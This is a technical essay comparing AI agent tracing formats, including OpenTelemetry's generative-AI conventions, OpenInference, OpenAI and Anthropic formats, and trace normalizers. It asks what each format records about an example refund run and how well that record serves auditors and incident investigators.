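# Competing Standards for AI Agent Traces and Audit Records: Do They Help or Hinder Oversight?

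## What an agent trace is and who relies on it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and calls software tools to carry it out. An agent trace is the linked record of one run, from the request that started it to the last action. Companies collect traces mainly to keep their agents working. Engineers use them to find a slow step, a failed call or the source of an unexpected bill. When an agent does harm, its trace may be the best available account of what happened, so investigators, auditors and regulators rely on traces too.

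Open projects, individual vendors and standards groups have each published their own formats for these records, and some of the standards are still drafts. Much of the shared vocabulary comes from OpenTelemetry, a vendor-neutral open-source project for collecting traces, metrics and logs from any kind of software. The project has extended its scheme to generative AI.

### How one refund becomes a trace

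Suppose a shop runs a support agent, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent handles the request in about six seconds. The model calls a lookup tool, which returns the order's details. It then calls a payment tool, which refunds £40, and writes a short reply to the customer.

The model takes in text and puts out text, but it doesn't record the trace. The software around it, called the harness, builds its prompts, runs its tools and keeps its session. Code called instrumentation produces trace data from the running program, and it usually sits in the harness or in a library that the harness loads. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes the work of writing instrumentation as finding suitable points in a framework to hook into, mapping the framework's operations to agreed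 names, testing the output and keeping up as the framework changes. A trace therefore contains what the instrumentation's developer chose to capture.

A span is the record of one timed step. The instrumentation opens a span when the harness begins a piece of work and closes it when the work ends. The refund run produces six spans.

| Span | Parent | Seconds | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent refund_helper` | none | 0.0–6.2 | The whole run |
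| `chat` | `invoke_agent` | 0.1–1.6 | Model asks for the order lookup |
| `execute_tool lookup_order` | `invoke_agent` | 1.6–1.9 | Lookup tool returns the order |
| `chat` | `invoke_agent` | 1.9–3.4 | Model asks for a refund |
| `execute_tool issue_refund` | `invoke_agent` | 3.4–4.9 | Payment tool sends the money |
| `chat` | `invoke_agent` | 4.9–6.1 | Model writes the reply |

The name in the first row follows OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*; the operation names in the other rows come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. A semantic convention is an agreed list of names and meanings for spans and for their attributes, the named values that a span carries. In the JSON layout of OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, the project's introduction to the subject, the payment step might look like this, with invented values:

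```
{
  "name": "execute_tool issue_refund",
  "context": {
    "trace_id": "4f1d8a0c6be27395d1a04e7b92c3f658",
    "span_id": "e2a95d10f37b8c42"
  },
  "parent_id": "a04b77c1529ed3f6",
  "start_time": "2026-11-30T10:14:03.4Z",
  "end_time": "2026-11-30T10:14:04.9Z",
  "attributes": {
    "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
    "gen_ai.tool.name": "issue_refund",
    "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "call_93"
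  }
}
```

All six spans share the `trace_id`. The `parent_id` here is the `span_id` of `invoke_agent`, the root span, which has no parent. If the shop's payment processor also runs tracing, the harness can send the `trace_id` and this span's `span_id` with the payment request, and the processor can then record its own spans as children of this one. OpenTelemetry's specification *Overview* allows for traces that cross process, network and security boundaries in this way. If the processor settles the refund later in a separate trace, for example overnight from a queue, an optional span link can associate the two without making one the parent of the other.

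By default, the payment span contains no amount, order number or customer. OpenTelemetry makes a tool's arguments and result opt-in, along with the model's instructions and its input and output messages. It cites storage costs, regulation and the need for separate access rules for user data. An operator can choose to record the content on the span, or keep it in external storage and put only a reference on the span. In the April 2026 text, a common format for that reference was still planned, and the agent conventions had the status "Development". The conventions now have their own repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice at the old address.

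A shop that installs such instrumentation and changes no settings will know that a refund tool ran for a second and a half without an error. That is weak evidence that the refund was correct, because a span's status stays "Unset" unless something fails or a developer sets it. Refunds to the right and wrong customers can leave spans that differ only in their identifiers and times.

The trace also doesn't establish why the payment went out. The second model call came just before it, but the model's request for the tool is in the output messages, which are off by default. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately leave "came after" out of their list of relations between steps, because sequence alone does not establish dependence. They distinguish links that the harness or runtime emits, links that a person or model infers afterwards,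 and links that the agent declares. If the refund agent writes that the order qualified under the 30-day policy, that sentence is a declaration. It may be true, but it is model output, not an observation of the computation that led to the payment.

### Transport and meaning

Finished spans leave the program through an exporter. Many operators send them first to a collector, an intermediate program that can alter them. Honeycomb, which sells trace storage and analysis, describes a typical sequence in *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026): the collector receives the data, standardizes differing names, redacts sensitive content and exports the rest. The spans end up in the backend, the system that stores and displays traces. Software may therefore have renamed some parts of the refund trace and deleted others before anyone opens it there.

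This depends on two agreements that people often confuse. The first is a transport protocol, such as the OpenTelemetry Protocol (OTLP), which specifies how a program packages and sends spans. The second is a semantic convention, which specifies what the contents mean. OpenTelemetry (2026) makes the same distinction in an overview of its components, where the protocol governs exchange and the conventions give separate authors a shared way to describe what they observe.

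Agreement on transport has spread quickly. Anthropic documents OTLP export from its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, to any backend that accepts the protocol. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reported that the company had added trace export to its main developer platform in October, in public beta. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes OTLP-conformant output containing turns, messages, model calls, actions, metric scores and feedback from its customer-service agents. Any OTLP collector should be able to read that file, but OTLP does not define whether a Salesforce "action" corresponds to an `execute_tool` span.

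Backends rely on the attributes recorded in a trace. Honeycomb, for example, requires a conversation identifier, an agent name and an operation type on agent spans before it can group them properly. Honeycomb warns that a span without an agent name appears in its timeline as "Unknown". The data arrives intact, but the display cannot attribute it to an agent.

### Telemetry and audit records

Telemetry is data that an operator keeps to run a system. OpenTelemetry's 2025 post *AI Agent Observability* lists monitoring and troubleshooting as its usual purposes, and adds that for agents it also feeds evaluation tools that help improve the agent's quality. An audit record is meant to let someone other than the operator check what was done and under whose authority.

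Because their purposes differ, developers and auditors need different information from a trace. TinyFish, in a commentary on the OpenTelemetry conventions, observed that the attributes for agent identity (an id, a name and a version) identify the software that ran. That is what a developer needs, but an auditor wants to know who authorised the agent to act, under what constraints, and whether the constraints held, which the identity attributes don't record. In the refund run, a developer would need only the name `refund_helper` and version 2.1 to identify the agent, but an auditor would still not know who gave it access to the payment tool or up to what sum.

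In practice the terms overlap. Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector* uses "audit trail" for the prompts, tool inputs and outputs, and document references that its Microsoft Office agents send to a collector run by the customer. This record is much fuller than the default telemetry described above, although it is sent in a similar way, and the customer controls how long to keep it. A company can use it to check its own use of the agents, but an outsider checking on the company would still depend on the company's copy.

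Auditability is the degree to which an authorised outsider can reconstruct an agent's decisions and actions and verify the reconstruction. To reconstruct the refund, the outsider needs the customer's message, the order data that the lookup returned, the arguments of the payment call and whatever permission lay behind it. To verify it, the outsider also needs some reason to believe that the shop has not edited the record or removed unfavourable parts. Wang and colleagues grade protection against such changes as logged, tamper-evident or attested. They found no mention of tamper-evidence, signing or attestation in the descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they compared. Without such protection, a trace is only as trustworthy as whoever holds it. Their selection was curated, so better-protected systems may exist outside it. The finding is still a problem for audits, because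 the people who read a trace are often not the people who produced it.

### Who reads a trace

The formats serve developers best. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* opens with an agent that took 45 seconds to answer a simple question and asks whether the model, a slow tool or a retry loop caused the delay. Durations, error types and token counts (a measure of how much text the model processed) usually show the cause, and a developer who needs more can often rerun the agent with content capture switched on.

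Operators look at traces across thousands of runs. Anthropic's Agent SDK documentation lists typical questions: which tools the agents called, how long each model request took, how many tokens the agents used, and where failures occurred. Operators can answer most of these questions without the text of any individual conversation.

A safety team needs a trace's content, sometimes before the agent acts. For example, a check can stop a £4,000 refund on a £40 order only if it sees the arguments of the payment call before the tool runs. Wang and colleagues therefore pair safety enforcement with records of single tool calls and their parameters, while coarse audits can work from records of whole runs.

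Incident investigators arrive after the event, often from outside the organization, and cannot rerun it. If the shop refunded the wrong person, they have to determine whether the model misread a correct order record or followed a false one, and they can tell only from the stored result of the lookup. They also need the versions of the agent and the model that were in use that day. The model's vendor or the payment processor may hold part of the evidence.

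Regulators may have access to traces because the law requires companies to keep logs. They need records that mean the same thing across many companies, and reasons to trust records that those companies produced themselves. They will seldom care about a single refund, and the speed and cost data that fill much of a typical trace are of little use to them.

### Three kinds of fragmentation

Fragmentation is the coexistence of incompatible formats. The word covers three different problems, and they call for different remedies.

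The mildest is a difference in names, which occurs even within one standard. Greptime's (2026) history of the OpenTelemetry conventions lists the replacement of `gen_ai.system` by `gen_ai.provider.name` in version 1.37. OpenTelemetry meanwhile told the maintainers of existing instrumentation not to change the version they emit by default, so two organizations can both follow OpenTelemetry but record the model's provider under different names. A lookup table fixes that, but not the reverse case, where one name covers different facts. For example, OpenTelemetry warns that the value of `gen_ai.provider.name` may differ from the model's actual provider, because many hosting services accept requests through OpenAI's client libraries.

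Formats also differ in the facts they record. Suppose the shop requires a member of staff to approve any refund above £30. Anthropic's session format has an event for this, which records the identifier of the pending tool call and a result of "allow" or "deny". OpenTelemetry's April 2026 attribute list for tool spans has no such field. The shop could add a custom attribute, but other companies' software would not be set up to read it. If the shop keeps only the standard span, converting it to another format later cannot recover the approval.

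The remaining differences are in how records are linked and protected. OpenTelemetry links spans by trace and parent identifiers, while Anthropic's approval event refers to a tool call by that call's own identifier. Two companies might record the same facts under the same names and still share no identifier for matching the shop's payment span to the processor's transaction. If one company signs its records and the other keeps an ordinary log that any administrator can edit, an outsider can verify only the signed part of their joint account.

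### Two claims about a common standard

In a 2025 post, OpenTelemetry argued for shared conventions because tools for observing and evaluating agents come from many vendors, and without such conventions a user can end up tied to the format of one vendor or framework. Extended from software operations to oversight, the argument becomes the stronger claim that cross-vendor incident analysis requires a shared standard. Such analysis means explaining one incident, or comparing many, using records from several companies' systems. On this view, even if the shop, the model vendor and the payment processor each kept careful records, an investigator could not piece together the refund from them without a shared standard.

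The opposing claim is that settling on a standard early entrenches a weak idea of auditability. The leading conventions grew out of debugging. Once backends, contracts and perhaps laws depend on them, users may be locked in, because switching is harder for each of them than staying, even when a better standard exists. A trace with no amount, no approver and no protection against editing would then pass as an adequate record, largely because everyone keeps similar ones.

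Both claims could be true, since a standard might let investigators combine records from many companies and also limit what they find in them. The claim about incident analysis would be false if investigators did just as well with translation tools or the vendors' raw records, and the one about early standards would be false if conventions like these turned out to be easy to extend after wide adoption.

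## What the competing formats record

How much an investigator can learn about the £40 refund depends first on the format the shop used to record the run. All the common formats can show that a model answered and a tool was involved. They differ in what they record about the amount, the order number, the model's exact words and the time of each step, and a dispute over the refund would depend on those facts.

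### The refund in four formats

Arize, which sells AI monitoring and evaluation tools, publishes OpenInference, a set of attributes for OpenTelemetry spans. The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, creates trace objects in OpenAI's own format. Anthropic's message history is a list of messages rather than a trace. A harness sends the list to a Claude model with every request, because the model keeps nothing between requests. The harness has to hold the list while the agent runs, and a developer can save it afterwards.

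The table compares these three with the OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI. An asterisk marks content that OpenTelemetry instrumentation records only if the operator turns it on.

| Part of the run | OpenTelemetry GenAI | OpenInference | OpenAI Agents SDK | Anthropic message history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | `invoke_agent` span with `gen_ai.agent.name` | `AGENT` span with `agent.name` | Trace with `workflow_name`, containing an `agent` span | The `messages` list |
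| Model call | `chat` span with `gen_ai.request.model` | `LLM` span with `llm.model_name` | `response` or `generation` span | Message with the role `assistant` |
| Model's request for the refund | `tool_call` part in `gen_ai.output.messages`* | `message.tool_calls` under `llm.output_messages` | `output` of a `generation` span, or text behind a `response_id` | `tool_use` block |
| Tool that ran | `gen_ai.tool.name` on an `execute_tool` span | `tool.name` on a `TOOL` span | `name` on a `function` span | No separate entry |
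| Amount and order number | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`* | `input.value` | `input` | `input` in the `tool_use` block |
| Payment tool's answer | `gen_ai.tool.call.result`* | `output.value` | `output` | `content` in a `tool_result` block |
| Link from request to tool run | `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `tool_call.id` and `tool.id` | Parent and order of spans | `tool_use_id` |
| Conversation | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | `session.id` | `group_id` | None |
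| Times | Start and end of each span | Start and end of each span | `started_at`, `ended_at` | None |

In OpenInference, the attributes of the payment step might look like this, again with invented values:

```
"openinference.span.kind": "TOOL",
"tool.name": "issue_refund",
"input.value": "{\"order\": \"K-1182\", \"amount_gbp\": 40}",
"output.value": "{\"status\": \"refunded\"}"
```

This span includes the amount and the order number, which the default span under OpenTelemetry's own conventions omits. Both are technically OpenTelemetry spans that travel over the same protocol and nest in the same way, so a company could truthfully tell an auditor that it "uses OpenTelemetry" in either case.

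OpenAI's `function` span also holds the tool's input and output. For model calls, the SDK uses OpenAI's Responses API by default, and the span it exports holds a `response_id` while the text stays with OpenAI. An investigator with only the shop's copy of the trace could see that the refund tool ran and with what arguments, but would need OpenAI's stored response, or a separate copy, to read what the model wrote when it called the tool.

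The message history is strong on that point, because the `tool_use` block contains the request with its arguments and the `tool_result` block contains what the model read next. But the list has no times, and the harness, not the payment tool, writes the `tool_result` block. If a faulty harness reported "refunded" after a payment had failed, the history would contain the false result and no sign of the failure. In a long run, a harness may also replace early messages with a summary to stay within the model's input limit, which leaves the final list incomplete.

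Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents on its own infrastructure, offers customers a fuller alternative. Anthropic keeps an event log for each session that records each event's type, such as `user.message` or `agent.message`, and its `processed_at` time. The web console shows each tool call with its result, and only the customer's developers and administrators can view session content there.

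### The OpenTelemetry conventions in detail

The April 2026 text of the OpenTelemetry conventions lists eight operations. Four are model calls (`chat`, `generate_content`, `text_completion` and `embeddings`), and `retrieval` is a search of stored material. The other three, `create_agent`, `invoke_agent` and `execute_tool`, describe the agent. A later version added `invoke_workflow`.

A `create_agent` span records the creation of an agent, usually on a remote service. The refund trace has no such span because the agent already existed when the customer wrote. Operators can record an agent's instructions in this span, among other places, so someone looking for them may need the earlier trace that contains it, which the shop may no longer have.

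An `invoke_agent` span covers one run of the agent. Its kind is `INTERNAL` if the agent runs inside the shop's own program and `CLIENT` if the shop calls an agent service elsewhere. In the `CLIENT` case, the shop's instrumentation times the call from outside, and the agent's steps appear only if the service supplies its own spans. OpenTelemetry has since split the two cases into separate definitions. The same later version includes an `invoke_workflow` span, which covers a larger process. If the shop added a second agent to check refunds for fraud, one workflow span could be the parent of both agents' spans.

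An `execute_tool` span records a tool's execution. A tracing library cannot always create this span, because the shop's own code often runs the tool. If the library wraps only the model client, it can capture the model's request for a refund and the result the harness sends back, but it cannot time the payment in between. The shop's developers then have to create the span themselves.

Each attribute in the conventions has a requirement level. On an `invoke_agent` span, only the operation's name and the provider's name are "Required". The agent's name, identifier and version, along with the conversation's identifier, are "Conditionally Required", which here means that the instrumentation must include them if the application supplies them. Token counts, the response identifier and settings such as temperature are "Recommended". The messages, system instructions and tool definitions are "Opt-In".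 A span containing little more than `invoke_agent` and `openai` can therefore conform fully if the framework supplied no other data.

OpenTelemetry recommends, but does not require, recording `gen_ai.response.model`, the name of the model that answered. This can differ from `gen_ai.request.model`, the name that the shop asked for. In OpenTelemetry's examples, the requested model is `gpt-4` and the responding model is `gpt-4-0613`, a dated version. Without the response value, an investigator may know which product the shop used but not which model made the decision.

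With content capture on, the trace includes the messages, which the conventions require to be in the order the model received them and in a fixed JSON structure. The model's request for the refund becomes a part of type `tool_call`, with an identifier, a name and arguments, and the payment tool's response becomes a `tool_call_response` with the same identifier. Such a trace holds most of what the message history holds, plus times. However, the conventions let instrumentation offer ways to filter or truncate messages, so part of the text may still be missing.

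OpenTelemetry separately recommends against recording tool definitions by default, because they can be large. But if an agent refunded the wrong customer without checking their identity, the definitions would show whether it had an identity-checking tool, which the calls alone would not.

Many operators keep only a sample of their traces, and the sampler may decide whether to keep a trace as soon as a span begins. The conventions therefore call for recording the operation, provider, model and server address at that point. These details don't distinguish a refund that will go wrong from one that won't, so a sampler that decides then will discard both at the same rate.

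The other rule is that a span for a model call should cover the whole logical operation, including automatic retries, according to *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, a developer's guide (Holloran, 2026). The span then records the operation's full duration, but one `chat` span may stand for several requests to the model's vendor. The vendor's count of requests in a run may therefore differ from that of the company recording the trace.

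Even token counts can mean different things. The conventions define `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` as the total, including tokens that the vendor read from a cache. Holloran points out that OpenAI's own count also includes cached tokens, while Anthropic's `input_tokens` covers only the uncached part. For a request with 10,000 input tokens, 9,000 of them from the cache, instrumentation that copies each vendor's field will record 10,000 for OpenAI and 1,000 for Anthropic under the same attribute name. Anthropic reports the cached tokens in separate fields, so they can be added to get the total, but only if someone knows this is necessary.

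### From rival names to version 1.41

Developers had no common vocabulary for tracing language models in 2023, and several groups wrote their own. *OpenTelemetry Semantic Conventions Extension for Large Language Models* (2023), a package from the start-up Traceloop, first appeared on 14 September and went through thirteen versions by the end of the year. Arize was developing OpenInference in the same period. Both projects began their field names with `llm.`, which made the formats look more compatible than they were. Traceloop recorded the requested model as `llm.request.model`, while Arize used `llm.model_name`.

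OpenTelemetry set up a working group on generative AI in 2024, and the group chose the prefix `gen_ai.`. Its early conventions recorded each message of a conversation as a separate event. According to Greptime, the group dropped this design because long conversations produced many small events that were hard to search and to match with one another. Version 1.37 changed how chat history is recorded and renamed the provider attribute.

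Version 1.38 added an event for evaluation results, so that a quality score could be recorded with the output it rated. It also added tool definitions and details of tool calls. Until then the tool span had no standard attribute for a tool's arguments, so a shop following the conventions had no standard place to record the £40. Version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to outside tools. Version 1.40 added the retrieval span, attributes for cached tokens and a guide to calculating Anthropic's input count. Version 1.41 added `invoke_workflow`, reasoning tokens (the text a model generates while working towards an answer) and measurements for streamed responses. It also split `invoke_agent` and required a tool span's name to include the tool.

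These five versions made the conventions much more useful to developers, and the tool-call details also help investigators. But Greptime's list includes nothing about who authorised an action, whether a person approved it, or how to detect later changes to the record. The conventions might still add these things, but their absence suggests that the people proposing additions have mostly been those who run and debug agents.

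The working text then moved to a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the AI infrastructure company TrueFoundry, dates the move to June 2026 and says it was made so that the generative AI conventions could change and carry version numbers independently of the rest. The new repository was already active by 22 May, when a listing showed 123 open issues.

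The move has not yet produced a stable standard. Wang reports that the repository had no official release as of 21 August, and on 4 December Holloran found that everything in it still had the status "Development". Names can change at that stage, and one appears to have changed already. The April text calls the count of tokens written to a cache `gen_ai.usage.cache_creation.input_tokens`, while Holloran's December examples replace `cache_creation` with `cache_write`. Holloran advises developers to pin the version of their instrumentation and not to build a dashboard they cannot rename. An auditor who is told that a trace "follows the OpenTelemetry conventions" therefore also needs the version or date of those conventions.

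### What the other formats were built for

Arize designed OpenInference around evaluation, so besides `LLM`, `TOOL` and `AGENT`, its span kinds include a retriever, a reranker (a program that reorders search results), a guardrail and an evaluator. A retriever span can hold the text and relevance score of each document that the search returned, because an evaluator needs those documents to judge whether an answer was faithful to its sources. If the refund agent had searched the shop's policy pages, an OpenInference trace could show which version of the 30-day rule the search had returned.

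Traceloop built OpenLLMetry, which is both a format and a collection of instrumentation libraries, so that companies could see model calls in the monitoring systems they already had. Its own attributes are broad. `traceloop.span.kind` distinguishes workflows, tasks, agents and tools, while `traceloop.entity.input` and `traceloop.entity.output` hold any input and output. OpenLLMetry is easy to confuse with the official OpenTelemetry project. Coralogix, an observability vendor, warns its customers that the package `opentelemetry-instrumentation-anthropic` comes from OpenLLMetry, not from OpenTelemetry's own collection. The package still uses the old attribute `gen_ai.system`, and its change to the newer names is unfinished.

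LangSmith is the commercial product of LangChain, which makes a popular framework for building applications on language models. Developers use it to inspect a failed run, turn it into a test case and check whether a new version of the application does better. Its basic unit is the "run", which has `inputs`, `outputs`, a `run_type` and a `parent_run_id`. A run can also have feedback and a `reference_example_id` that links the run to an example in a test set. The feedback might help an investigator, since it can show that someone had marked refunds as wrong before the one in dispute.

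Langfuse, an open-source rival, has similar aims but puts more emphasis on managing prompts. It stores costs and scores, and its traces contain "observations". Observations of model calls, called "generations", can link to a named and numbered version of a prompt. This link helps after an incident because the shop may have rewritten the agent's instructions several times since, and the other formats leave it to the operator to record which version was in use.

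Model and cloud vendors instead designed their formats to help customers debug agents on the vendors' platforms. OpenAI's trace objects have a special span for a handoff, the transfer of a conversation from one agent to another, because handoffs are a central feature of its SDK. Amazon Bedrock's agent traces include a `rationale`, the model's stated reasoning for its next step. This field is convenient to read, but it is a declaration by the model, in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' sense of the word, and investigators should treat it as one.

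None of these formats was designed for outside investigators, but several favour keeping the text of inputs and outputs for evaluation, and investigators need that text too. If a company replaced an evaluation format with OpenTelemetry's conventions and kept the default settings, its records would use common field names but would no longer include the text. This gives some support to the worry about early standards, although the company could change the setting to keep the text from future runs.

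### Vendors move towards OpenTelemetry

The builders of rival formats now support OpenTelemetry. Langfuse rebuilt its SDKs on it in 2025, and LangSmith accepts its traces. A larger change came in 2026, when model vendors began exporting traces themselves.

Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (14 October 2026) announced traces from Managed Agents, the Messages API (Anthropic's basic interface to its models) and its SDKs. The traces follow the generative AI conventions. Anthropic lists a dozen or so products that can receive them, including those of Arize, Langfuse and LangChain, each of which records runs in its own way. The list already included Unity Gateway, from the data company Databricks, and Anthropic added the same company's MLflow in November, according to *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces* (Daws, 2026). The conventions now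 give these companies a common input format, whatever they do with the data afterwards.

Anthropic offers two ways to export spans, and they record different things. Digital Matters' *Claude OpenTelemetry Tracing Is in Beta* (2026), a guide for web agencies, compares them using Anthropic's documentation. An administrator can add a destination in Anthropic's console, and Anthropic's servers then send spans there for every request, whatever software made it. The customer's own program can also produce spans through an Anthropic SDK, available in seven languages. The server route covers tools that Anthropic runs, such as web search, but not tools that run on the customer's side.

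The refund tool is of the second type. If the shop used only the server route, its trace would contain three model calls and no span for the payment. The SDK route would include the payment if the shop ran the tool through the SDK's tool runner, but not if the shop's program handled the call itself. Digital Matters adds that customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud can use only the SDK route, except on a version of Anthropic's platform on Amazon's cloud. If a customer turns on both routes, the spans arrive in one trace.

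Gaps also appear where another company's software collects the record. LangChain provides a wrapper that sends Managed Agents sessions to LangSmith, but it traces only a session's top-level events. When the main agent delegates part of a task to a subagent, the subagent's events go to a separate stream that the wrapper does not yet support. If the shop's main agent had handed the payment to a subagent, the LangSmith trace would lack the subagent's steps.

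Tools that support OpenTelemetry can send different kinds of data. The project distinguishes traces, which are trees of timed steps, from metrics, which are numbers over time, and logs, which record single events. Tech Adventures in Business Central's *"Dev X used 200k tokens with Opus" is not telemetry* (2026), a practitioner's account from October, describes collecting data from two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot. Claude Code sent metrics and events, and Copilot sent traces and metrics. A manager comparing the two would have a list of events from Claude Code and a tree of timed steps from Copilot. Anthropic offers traces from Claude Code as an option, so the difference is partly due to configuration.

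That practitioner had first written a small program to send events from Claude Code to Microsoft's monitoring service. The program worked, but the practitioner had to keep maintaining the schema and authentication and adapt it whenever an update renamed an event. Built-in export removed that work, which is probably a large part of OpenTelemetry's appeal to people who have no particular interest in standards. The OpenTelemetry project has the same problem on a larger scale, since each new framework needs its own instrumentation. In November it described tests in which a team of AI agents plans and writes the instrumentation, a tool called Weaver checks it against the conventions, and engineers review the result.

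Some of the most useful facts for oversight remain outside the common vocabulary. Claude Code's events have Anthropic-specific names such as `claude_code.user_prompt`. For Cowork, its agent for general office work, Anthropic exports an event that records whether the user approved or rejected a tool action, or the software started it automatically under existing permissions. A `prompt.id` links everything that followed from one user prompt. These records are close to what an auditor of the refund would want, and Anthropic sends them over OpenTelemetry's protocol. But the standard tool span has no field for approvals, so a company receiving the data has to know Anthropic's event to use it. The monitoring company Fiddler has done that work for one product. *Claude Code Integration* describes how Fiddler maps data from Claude Code, including permission decisions, to its own schema.

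### What stays out by default

By default, OpenTelemetry leaves out prompts, answers and tool arguments. Holloran adds two practical reasons to the project's own: long prompts can exceed a backend's size limit for an attribute, and the company that stores the traces probably has looser access controls than its customer's own database. The second reason applies directly to the shop, whose customers gave it their order details to make a purchase, not to have them stored in a debugging tool.

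The setting has four values: no content, content on spans, content on events, or both. Holloran calls the variable `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_CONTENT`, but Coralogix calls it `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT`. OpenLLMetry ignores both and reads `TRACELOOP_TRACE_CONTENT`. Programs generally ignore variables they don't recognise, so an operator who sets the wrong one may believe for months that the shop is keeping its agents' messages.

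Most formats that grew out of evaluation and debugging have the opposite default. OpenInference and OpenLLMetry record inputs and outputs unless the operator turns this off, as do the standard integrations for LangSmith and Langfuse. OpenAI's Agents SDK has tracing on by default, includes the inputs and outputs of model and tool calls, and sends the traces to OpenAI. Two shops with the same agent could therefore hold very different evidence about identical refunds only because they had installed different libraries.

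Anthropic's products differ in what they record by default. On the Claude Platform, the initial setting is "Metadata only", according to Digital Matters, and "Full content" is optional. In Cowork, Anthropic replaces the names of skills and plugins from other companies with a placeholder unless the customer's content settings include tool details. With the placeholder, an investigator could see that the agent had used a third-party plugin but not which one. The Microsoft Office agents send the full text to a collector once a customer has set one up.

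The platform's default is somewhat at odds with the use that Anthropic recommends. Anthropic's October announcement advises customers to review an agent's traces and widen its access as it proves reliable. With metadata alone, the shop could not tell how many of 500 refunds that ran without errors had gone to the right person. It would presumably want to know this before raising the agent's limit from £40 to £400.

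Digital Matters advises agencies to leave the "Full content" setting off until their client agrees in writing to send prompts and responses to the tracing vendor. This is a sensible way to protect the client's customers, but it means that content capture often depends on an agreement made before anything has gone wrong. A shop that turns the setting on after a complaint about a refund will record the next refund in full, but it will have to find the missing text of the disputed one elsewhere, such as in a saved message history or the payment processor's files.

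## What is lost when traces are translated

If the shop's traces use one set of names and an investigator's software expects another, someone has to convert them. In principle, a shared convention makes this unnecessary. OpenTelemetry describes the goal as a contract that separate authors can all follow, so that a web request looks the same whichever library recorded it. Engineers at the monitoring company groundcover expected AI traces to work this way but spent weeks writing a converter. Dotis (2026), in *Lessons from Building an OTel Normalizer for GenAI (Part 1)*, reports that although every product they encountered supported OpenTelemetry, no two emitted the same attributes.

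### One model call through the normalizer

OpenTelemetry's own converter is the GenAI Normalizer, a component of its collector. It arrived in May 2026, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), and changes OpenInference and OpenLLMetry attributes into the standard ones, so a company can switch vocabulary without touching its instrumentation. Suppose the refund shop uses OpenInference. The model call that asks for the refund might reach the collector with these attributes among others (the values are invented):

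```
openinference.span.kind = "LLM"
llm.model_name = "model-x"
llm.token_count.prompt = 812
llm.output_messages.0.message.role = "assistant"
llm.output_messages.0.message.tool_calls.0.tool_call.function.name
    = "issue_refund"
llm.output_messages.0.message.tool_calls.0.tool_call.function.arguments
    = "{\"order\": \"K-1182\", \"amount_gbp\": 40}"
```

OpenInference flattens messages by storing each piece as a separate attribute, with numbers in the attribute's name that give the piece's position. For example, the last line holds the arguments of the first tool call in the first output message.

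Dynatrace's *Get started with OpenInference and AI Observability*, a guide from another monitoring vendor, lists the mappings. The processor translates the span's kind, so `LLM` becomes `chat` and `TOOL` becomes `execute_tool`. It renames the simple attributes, such as the model and the token count. For the messages it has to collect every attribute that belongs to the list, put the pieces in order and build one nested structure. The span then leaves the collector like this:

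```
gen_ai.operation.name = "chat"
gen_ai.request.model = "model-x"
gen_ai.usage.input_tokens = 812
gen_ai.output.messages = [{"role": "assistant", "parts": [
    {"type": "tool_call", "name": "issue_refund",
     "arguments": {"order": "K-1182", "amount_gbp": 40}}]}]
```

A small programming mistake in the message step could lose messages that had reached the converter intact. If the converter looked for the exact key `llm.output_messages`, it would find nothing, because every real key continues with a number and a field. The simple attributes don't depend on that step, so a converted refund span could have a model name and a token count but no text. It would look just like a span from a shop that had left content capture off.

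Recovering from such a bug requires the original attributes, which the normalizer deletes if a setting called `remove_originals` is on. The setting is off by default. Villela, who tried the normalizer on two small programs and described the results on Dynatrace's community site, suggests leaving it off at first to compare the old and new attributes. Dynatrace's sample configuration turns it on, which avoids storing everything twice but leaves no originals to translate again if a mapping turns out to be wrong.

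Another setting, `overwrite_schema_url`, replaces the address that identifies the conventions a span was written under. Villela advises turning it on only if every attribute in use has been normalized. An investigator would prefer it off, since the original address is one of the few signs that a span was translated. Dynatrace's samples at least add an attribute naming OpenInference as the source.

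The payment span is harder to translate than the model call. OpenInference keeps a tool's arguments in `input.value`. Dynatrace's list maps a tool's name and description, but it doesn't map `input.value` to `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`. The £40 would therefore probably stay in `input.value`, and a search for the standard attribute would miss it.

### Which losses can be repaired

Wrong names are the easiest fault to fix. The groundcover engineers found the model's name in six places, and they found 26 spellings of 15 provider names, including `aws`, `AWS`, `bedrock` and `amazon_bedrock` for one service. Their converter handles the spellings with a lookup table and searches for the model's name in a fixed order of preference. Anyone can apply or correct such a table years later if the original values still exist.

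Wrong types are nearly as easy to fix, because the information is all there and a program can convert it. Some libraries send numbers as text. Compared character by character, "9000" ranks above "10000", so a search for unusually large model calls returns the wrong ones. Messages can have the same problem. In *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*, zxzinn (2025), a user of Vercel's AI SDK, complained that the SDK stored messages as JSON strings under its own `ai.*` names, so other companies' tools could not extract them without an adapter.

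A shared name with two meanings is more dangerous, because the value doesn't look wrong. The standard example is the cached tokens described earlier, which OpenAI includes in its input count and Anthropic does not. Groundcover calculates the cost of uncached input by subtracting cached tokens from the input count. If a request has 10,000 input tokens and 9,000 of them are cached, OpenAI reports an input count of 10,000, and the subtraction correctly gives 1,000. Anthropic reports 1,000, and the subtraction gives minus 8,000. Groundcover's converter therefore adds the cached tokens to the input count for Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock before subtracting.

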